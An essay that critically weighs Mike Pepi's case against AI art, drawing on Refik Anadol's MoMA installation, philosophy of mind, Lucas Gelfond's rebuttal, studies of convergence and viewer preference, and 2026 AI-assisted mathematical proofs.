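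Anadol answered Saltz in late 2023 in a quarrel on the social network X, which Schiffman (2023) describes in *Art Critic Jerry Saltz Gets Into Virtual Kerfuffle with AI Artist*. He first wrote "ChatGPT writes better than you", then complained that Saltz had "never talked to me, never visited my studio" and had no idea why he made art. The second reply is better, and it appeals to Pepi's own standard by saying that there was a person behind the work and that the critic had not asked him anything. It would carry more weight if the installation had told visitors some of what Saltz could have learned by asking. Salvaggio found that the information screen beside it showed scraps of code and numbers without context, which were more likely to mystify people than to inform them.

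Salvaggio's reading is the most generous of the three. He thought the work was beautiful and was more about the museum building than about AI. But he objected that the droning soundtrack and unexplained data encouraged people to feel awe at the machine, as if nobody could understand or resist it. He noted that one floor up, MoMA was showing *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), a wall-sized diagram by Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler that traces an Amazon Echo back to cobalt mines and miners' pay. His comparison is more useful than Pepi's because both works concern AI, and the diagram explains something about it.

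This is also close to Pepi's larger argument about digital utopianism. A visitor who leaves the lobby believing that AI is a mysterious mind has absorbed the ideology Pepi attacks in his book. Pepi could have made that case without discussing consciousness.

### From the lobby to the mind

Pepi goes much further. The introduction to Pepi's book lists the claims its chapters defend, starting with "Your brain is not a computer, and your computer is not a brain." At the end of the passage about MoMA, Pepi concludes that minds do not process information and that computation can only "blindly mimic" what brains do, so computers will never have consciousness, sentience or agency. Pepi therefore holds that some states of mind cannot be automated and that machines cannot have some kinds of intelligence.

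The book's readers gave its argument about AI little scrutiny. The Kirkus review reports Pepi's claim that computers cannot think and his regret that AI's promoters offer it as a replacement for the serendipity and feeling of artistic culture, but assesses neither. Open Letters Review's *Against Platforms by Mike Pepi* attacks the book's politics, calling its faith in existing institutions naive, and passes over AI. The hosts of Tasteland were sympathetic. One said that most AI is "just a computer that can do things really fast" and that, by the book's account, this is not intelligence. Pepi agreed that the term is marketing. Live Science published the MoMA passage under a headline saying that the hollowness of AI art "proves" machines can never emulate human intelligence.

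One hollow installation cannot prove a claim about all machines, any more than a dull painting proves that people cannot paint. *Unsupervised* also was not a test of machine intelligence. Pepi acknowledges that Anadol is careful to say the AI is not sentient, and Davis observed that its images looked like GAN art from before DALL-E 2. Support for the claim has to come from the argument about brains.

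As evidence, Pepi writes that people have always compared the mind to the technology of their day: clay in ancient times, steam engines in the nineteenth century, and later electrical machines. Psychologists began to call the brain an information processor soon after mainframe computers appeared. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of the comparison with computers, but it does not show that the comparison is false. Physicians came to describe the heart as a pump in an age that had pumps, and they were right. The electrical comparison was also partly right, since nerve cells signal electrically.

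Philosophers who think the mind is computational, such as Jerry Fodor and, in the 1960s, Hilary Putnam, would also deny that they are using a metaphor. In their view, a mental state is defined by what it does. Pain, for example, is whatever state is caused by injury and makes a creature wince and want the feeling to stop. If that is correct, the material doesn't matter, and a computer with the right organization would have a mind.

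Pepi can reasonably reject this theory, as many philosophers do, but his claim that minds do not process information is too strong to be believable. Someone who reads a bus timetable and works out when to leave the house has processed information. The serious question is whether minds do anything else, and in particular whether any amount of information processing could produce experience.

John Searle, the best-known opponent of the computational view, argued that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. He held that a program manipulates symbols according to their form, without access to their meaning, and that simulating thought does not produce it, just as simulating a rainstorm makes nobody wet. Pepi needs an argument like this one, but it would not fully support his position, because Searle regarded the brain as a machine and accepted that another machine might think if it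 had the same causal powers.

The end of the argument also has a gap. If computers can never be conscious, then conscious states cannot be automated, but whether there are "intelligences that machines cannot have" depends on which kinds of intelligence require consciousness. Some may not, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. On Tasteland, Pepi complained that chatbots "aren't exactly proactive" and have to be spoken to first. That may have been a fair description of the products of January 2025, but it is a poor basis for saying that machines will never have agency.

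Pepi does not need any of this theory to criticize Anadol. He only has to say that this generator meant nothing by the shapes on the screen, a claim Anadol would agree with.

### GANs and the tools that came after them

The passage also gets the technology wrong. Pepi defines generative AI as a type of deep learning "that uses generative adversarial networks to create new content", explains how a GAN's generator and discriminator compete, and then gives ChatGPT, Midjourney and DALL-E 2 as further examples. But GANs are only one kind of generative AI. DALL-E 2 is a diffusion model, as Gizmodo pointed out when *Unsupervised* opened, and Midjourney appears to be one too. ChatGPT produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, without a discriminator.

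Pepi's mistake of treating all generators as one kind of thing doesn't undermine his claim about consciousness, because he objects to computation and all of these systems compute. It does weaken his claim about art. He calls the promise of *Unsupervised* "a microcosm for generative AI", but nobody typed a description of what they wanted to see on that screen, whereas a Midjourney user does. Jason Allen spent some 80 hours getting the picture he wanted for the Colorado State Fair, and a viewer can ask him why he wanted it. Human intention has an unusually small part in *Unsupervised*, and Pepi applies his conclusion about it to tools that allow for more.

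### Two proofs from 2026

Pepi writes that computers "can solve equations, but they do not reason on their own". He also calls Anadol's work "combinatorial", meaning that it tries to make something new out of old data. He made a similar charge in 2022, when he said that machines can only remix. Work in mathematics has since tested both claims.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and had become perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. It limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from what mathematicians expect (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, 2026). Alpöge released the proof as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the maintainers of Lean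 and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof (quoted in Slashdot, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026). They had also confirmed that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis itself and not a similar statement.

In September OpenAI had published a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that the company put the whole result into Lean. Credit for the result is disputed because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems with Alpöge, building on a programme that two other mathematicians began.

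After this, it is hard to maintain that computers do not reason. A chain of 17 million lines in which every step follows is reasoning if anything is, and no person wrote it by hand. Pepi might stress the words "on their own", since Alpöge worked with Claude and a person chose the problem. Or he might say that real reasoning requires understanding what the symbols mean, but that would make his claim about consciousness, and nothing a computer proves could count against it.

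The remix charge is no more convincing. Claude cannot have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its training data, because nobody had one. The proof could still be called a recombination because it combines axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, but the same is true of every human mathematician's proof.

This does not make *Unsupervised* any more original. A GAN's discriminator rewards pictures for resembling the training pictures, so Anadol's screen would be expected to look like other art. Lean accepts any valid step, even one unlike earlier mathematics, so a program can search far from what people have already done and still find out whether it has made a mistake. Nobody has a checker like that for paintings. Pepi made a similar distinction on Tasteland in 2025, when he said that the hard sciences can mostly prove things right or wrong, while the humanities teach that "it's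 okay if there's no answer".

The proofs also leave open whether Claude experiences anything, and they give some support to what Pepi says about art. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude's written version runs to more than 250,000 pages. *"AI攻克黎曼猜想"获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), from the Chinese science news site 科学网, reports that the mathematicians Terence Tao and James Maynard expect their colleagues to need a long time to absorb the ideas. In the lobby at MoMA, Pepi complained of an "inability to think alongside what I saw", and most mathematicians cannot yet think alongside this proof either. They can still accept it, because it is correct whether or not anyone follows it. But if, as Pepi believes, much of a painting's value lies in the thinking it lets people do, that value depends on its viewers.

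## 2025 and 2026: replies, other critics and the evidence

By September 2025 artists had been experimenting with text-to-image tools for about three years, and Lucas Gelfond thought the critics were not paying attention. In his Spike essay, the most direct reply to Pepi in print, he calls the arguments of Pepi and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang "careless and unsound".

### Gelfond on control

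Gelfond complains that both critics judge AI art by the pictures people get from typing a sentence into a popular app. He calls these pictures "mass slop", slop being the usual word for generated work mass-produced with little care, and says they have no more to do with art than a snapshot of a parking space has to do with photographers. In *A Medium That Thinks*, the media theorist Lev Manovich makes the related complaint that most discussion treats AI as a social or ethical problem and gives readers little information about its properties as a medium.

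Gelfond cites the way three artists work as evidence. Jon Rafman made the short, television-like programmes in *Main Stream Media Network* (2025) from clips produced with Sora, Runway, Kling and other video generators. In the programmes, a winged deer smokes a cigarette in flight, and a person turns into a trash bag. Video generators often get gravity wrong or let one object become another, and Rafman deliberately uses these failures.

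Daryl Anselmo, a former art director, makes videos of subjects such as foamy creatures coming out of a bathroom wall. For each, Anselmo has to pick a model, a technique and a number of denoising steps, and perhaps train a LoRA, which adjusts a model's style. Anselmo also worked out how to apply separate prompts to different parts of one picture, and sometimes makes hundreds of versions of a video before choosing one. Bennett Waisbren learned by taking apart workflows other users had posted online, and now builds original ones.

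These artists' methods are very different from an idle session with Midjourney, which Pepi said in 2022 stays interesting for about 25 minutes. Gelfond is right that such a session was a poor test of what the tools can do. But he says more about how these artists work than about what their work means, and effort doesn't guarantee depth. The Easel's *The AI Slop of Pierre Huyghe* (2026) rounds up reviews of a 50-minute, big-budget film that Huyghe, a major artist, made with AI. One reviewer saw "undeniably powerful images" but thought the work risked boredom. Another wrote that Huyghe, with the greatest possible effort, "produces absolute emptiness".

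There is also some tension in Gelfond's case, since he says control is perhaps what distinguishes these tools, yet the images he likes best are the software's mistakes. Presumably Rafman kept the trash bag because it looked good, whether or not he had asked for it. Rafman says much of the work is curation. Pepi should have no trouble with that, since in 2018 he counted Tom White as an artist partly because of the decisions White made in the process. Art reviewers already draw distinctions of this kind. According to milescosmo, in *Generative AI In Art*, Loivaranta, Hautala and Lundman (2025) read 39 reviews of AI art and placed the works on a spectrum, from those in which the AI helped a little to those in which it did most of the work.

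The charge of carelessness fits Chiang better than Pepi. The sentences Gelfond quotes from Pepi are about "AI bros" who want to remove the artist, and Pepi had already predicted that artists would use AI for some steps of their work.

Gelfond says almost nothing about who gains from AI art. However skilled Anselmo is, a client who wants a cheap illustration can now get one without paying an illustrator. The companies behind Rafman's video generators benefit when a commercial gallery shows the results, much as Pepi argued in 2018. Anselmo and Waisbren complicate this a little, because both belong to a culture in which users share and modify open-source tools. Pepi's worry in *Against Platforms* that creative work will all move onto one company's platform applies much less to a model that an artist can download and alter.

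### What other critics object to

Chiang objects that a painter makes far more decisions than would fit into a prompt of a few hundred words. The objection fails against Anselmo's methods, since the prompt is only one of the decisions involved, but it still holds against someone who types one sentence and takes the first result.

The novelist Cory Doctorow also counts decisions, but he cares about their purpose. In *Why I don't like AI art*, he describes art as an attempt to pass a "big, numinous, irreducible feeling" from one mind to another. A novel contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tiny decisions, most of them unconscious, and he regards each one as an expression of intent. A thousand extra settings might therefore be enough for Chiang but not for Doctorow. Doctorow's view is close to Pepi's complaint that *Unsupervised* had no human act behind its shapes for a viewer to think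 about. Artists who use chance are a problem for both arguments.

The artist Hito Steyerl objects to the pictures themselves. She says generated images "converge around the average, the median" and calls them "hallucinated mediocrity". Experiments can partly test this objection, unlike Doctorow's.

Jacobin's *AI Art Is Weird, Sad, and Ugly. Let's Not Pretend Otherwise*, from December 2025, blames capitalism for AI art. The essay argues that capitalism separates people from the creative act by pointing them toward profit, and that AI art is the slop that results. It also mocks the pictures for limbs that appear and disappear, though Rafman deliberately collects much the same thing. Pepi also blamed capitalism in the 2023 roundtable, but he has put more effort into defending institutions.

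In *Free Notes*, an undated post in his newsletter, Pepi says the only thing stopping people from flooding platforms with slop is an institution that can say it has a mission and that the mission "doesn't include AI". He thinks Substack, the platform that hosts the newsletter, has no commitment beyond growth and making money, and has taken up journalism's mission only temporarily. In *slop capitalism*, Aidan Walker, who writes the newsletter with Pepi, credits him and others with describing how platforms have spent two decades "nibbling away" at the institutions that used to run the world.

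This gives Pepi an argument he lacked in 2023, when Stephanie Dinkins looked forward to art without gatekeepers. An editor or curator can turn down work that would draw a crowd, because drawing a crowd is not their purpose. But MoMA also has a mission, and it accepted *Unsupervised* into its permanent collection. Some platforms, meanwhile, are turning against AI-generated content while others embrace it, according to Platformer's *Notes on the third era of slop*. Pepi had asked what guards Substack would put in place, and *Slop/Counterslop* reports that in July 2026 Substack gave readers a tool that estimates how much of a post AI wrote. Pepi could reply that the company will drop the tool if it gets in the way of growth. He may be right, but the tool still shows that a platform can act against slop without having a mission.

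In the same post, Pepi repeats his 2018 dilemma that AI cannot both think for itself and be a passive tool like a camera, but he adds that he doubts the camera is passive either. This is a large concession, because if cameras shape the picture and photographers are still artists, then a tool can do some of the work without becoming the author, which is Gelfond's position.

Pepi does not use the word "tool" consistently. According to the Kirkus review of *Against Platforms*, he says that technology is just a tool. A later headline in his newsletter, *Heavy Machinery*, calls generative AI "a 'universal' tool desperately seeking a 'particular' use case".

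### Do generated pictures converge?

Pepi also writes in *Free Notes* that the people who build AI treat thought as a search for the right answer, whereas art has no problem to solve. An artist doesn't have to share the engineers' aims, as Rafman's use of errors shows. But the remark suggests why generated pictures might look alike. A program that has learned which images usually go with which words will tend to produce the usual ones.

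In *A Mean Defense*, Bauman (2025) replies to Chiang and Steyerl, who make this kind of objection, but does not discuss Pepi. Bauman is editor in chief of Le Random, which collects generative art. He points out that a generator learns patterns, such as two eyes above a nose, and produces new faces that follow them but differ in hair, lighting and expression. It does not average its training pictures, since the average of all faces would be a blur.

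He is right about the mechanism, but sampling can still give mostly typical results. Someone who picks people at random from a crowd may never find one of exactly average height, but will rarely find one who is seven feet tall.

Bauman also says that outputs are dull because nobody prompted the model for anything better, and that blaming the model is like blaming a paintbrush for a boring painting. The comparison is poor because a generator, unlike a paintbrush, fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. Pepi has complained in *Heavy Machinery* about a similar defence of language models, saying that their enthusiasts have moved on to "blaming the users".

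The details an image generator fills in can be very conventional. *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a test of how image generators depict abstract ideas, includes three pictures each of "marriage" and "freedom" by GPT-Image-2. The marriage pictures repeatedly used wedding rings and hearts, and the freedom pictures repeatedly used open arms or released birds. Six pictures is a small sample, and the pattern is at least partly specific to GPT-Image-2, because other models depicted the same ideas differently.

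Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, studied what AI systems produce without human guidance. They started with 100 scene descriptions, selected by computer to be as different from one another as possible. Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, drew each scene, and LLaVA described the drawing in at most 50 words. That description became the next prompt, and the loop ran 100 times. They repeated this with LLaVA at seven levels of randomness, for a total of 700 runs. One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents, passed through people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious red room.

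The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music".

This result supports Steyerl's charge, but less strongly than it first appears. Some of the groups are very broad, such as "natural landscapes and animals", and the number of groups depends on how one sorts the results, since most of the seven levels gave 15 or more when analysed separately. A 50-word description also omits most of what is in a picture, so some drift is inevitable. Hintze and colleagues acknowledge that stories and drawings also drift toward familiar forms when people pass them along a chain from memory.

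They also tried every pairing of four image generators with four captioning programs, and the pictures converged again. The captioning program explained 13.6 per cent of the variation in how far the description shifted from one step to the next, while the image generator explained only 0.2 per cent. The captions may therefore be partly responsible for the convergence. Gelfond could accept the whole experiment, because no artist he describes works this way.

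Evidence from people who post their own art bears more directly on the dispute. According to *SCADET*, a paper on detecting AI artwork, Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee found in 2024 that text-to-image tools raised artists' output by 25 per cent and the chance of a work gaining attention by 50 per cent. They also found that the average novelty of the artists' ideas fell.

The follow-up, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025), covers 31,076 people who posted digital art on one platform between August 2021 and December 2023. The researchers compared artists who adopted AI with similar artists who did not. They turned the subject of each work into text and mapped the texts, with the most unusual subjects at the outer edge. After Midjourney's release, adopters produced on average 2.2 per cent more works at this edge than non-adopters, but only because they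 made more works overall. At equal output, they would have produced 2.1 per cent fewer.

So AI increased the number of unusual works, but they made up a smaller share of what the adopters posted. It also spread these works more evenly among the adopters. The top tenth of adopters made nearly 35 per cent of them before the tools arrived and about 23 per cent by the end of 2023. Among the artists without AI, the top tenth's share stayed above 30 per cent throughout. This is some support for the claim that AI democratizes art, which Pepi doubts, although the change came after people could download and modify Stable Diffusion, not with the closed Midjourney.

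The study can't show whether AI makes style more uniform, because Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out how the pictures look. Works on many different odd subjects could still share the same glossy finish. The researchers also studied mainly hobbyists, and measured whether ideas were unusual, not whether they were good.

A similar pattern appears in writing. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers found these writers' stories more creative and enjoyable, but the stories were also more alike. This may be the most plausible form of the flattening charge, since each writer had a good reason to accept the help and the loss of variety only showed up when someone compared the stories.

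### Do people prefer human art?

Pepi predicted in 2023 that people would soon find they preferred human work. Whether he was right seems to depend on what people know. *Judging AI-generated paintings*, from October 2026, describes an experiment in which people saw AI and human paintings in unlabelled pairs. They could tell which was which more often than by chance, and they preferred the AI paintings. The study also found that people with different amounts of art education differed significantly in how well they could tell.

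Telling people that AI was used changes how they judge a work. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a 2025 review, reports that the more people believed AI had contributed to a work, the less deep, authentic and attractive they found it. They also rated it as more original, which is some evidence against the view that AI art strikes everyone as a remix.

These results count against Pepi's claim that generated pictures are shallow, if shallow means that viewers soon see through them, but they fit his theory of art quite well. If people like a picture less when they learn that software made it, they care about something other than how it looks, and Pepi has said since 2018 that the human side is what makes something art.

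But a preference for human work is of little use to artists if viewers cannot reliably recognise it. In *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI*, Revoy (2026) collects dozens of comments accusing him of using AI. He draws everything by hand and posts time-lapse recordings of the process, but commenters still accuse him. Regulation will help only a little. Anny Shaw, writing for Art Basel in July 2026, explains that EU rules due to apply that August require AI companies to put machine-readable markers in synthetic images, while galleries and museums need to disclose only works that legally count as deepfakes. Somebody has to vouch for other works, and galleries and museums already vouch for who made a painting, which is a better argument for Pepi's institutions than any he has given himself.

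### The predictions in 2026

Pepi also thought in 2023 that the hype about AI was near its peak, and he has not abandoned that view. In *Heavy Machinery* posts from around spring 2026, he writes that the moment for artificial general intelligence has passed and that its believers are "bracing for the bubble to pop".

This was wrong as a forecast about the technology. In 2023 he called language models a parlour trick, and in November 2026 one of them, Claude, helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis. Investors may still have paid too much for AI companies, as they did for internet companies in the 1990s, but the internet survived that crash, and the models would still work if share prices fell.

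A British government report published in June 2026 found that 22 per cent of visual arts businesses in the UK had adopted generative AI, against 51 per cent in the wider creative sector, Shaw writes. This fits Pepi's expectation of a preference for human work only loosely, because the figures measure adoption by businesses rather than audience demand, and a small gallery may have little use for an image generator. A smaller sign of the taste he predicted comes from It's Nice That's *Pablo Delcan allows everyone to become a non-AI artist* (2026), which reports that Delcan took thousands of prompts of the sort people give to AI, drew the answers by hand, and turned them into a hit book.

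Pepi's forecast about work is harder to judge. He said in 2023 that things would "get bad" in fields such as graphic design, but one of his 2026 headlines is "Slop, Fraud, yet Not Much Impact to Employment". Both could be true, because designers are a small part of the workforce and could lose a lot of work or income without noticeably changing national employment figures. A freelance illustrator also still counts as employed after getting fewer commissions at lower rates.

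Shaw expects scarcity, authorship and reputation to become more valuable as slop spreads, which is close to the hopeful future Pepi sketched in 2022. But she also warns that the money could go to a few technology companies and a handful of famous artists. Most artists would then be no better off, even if people came to prize human art as Pepi hoped.
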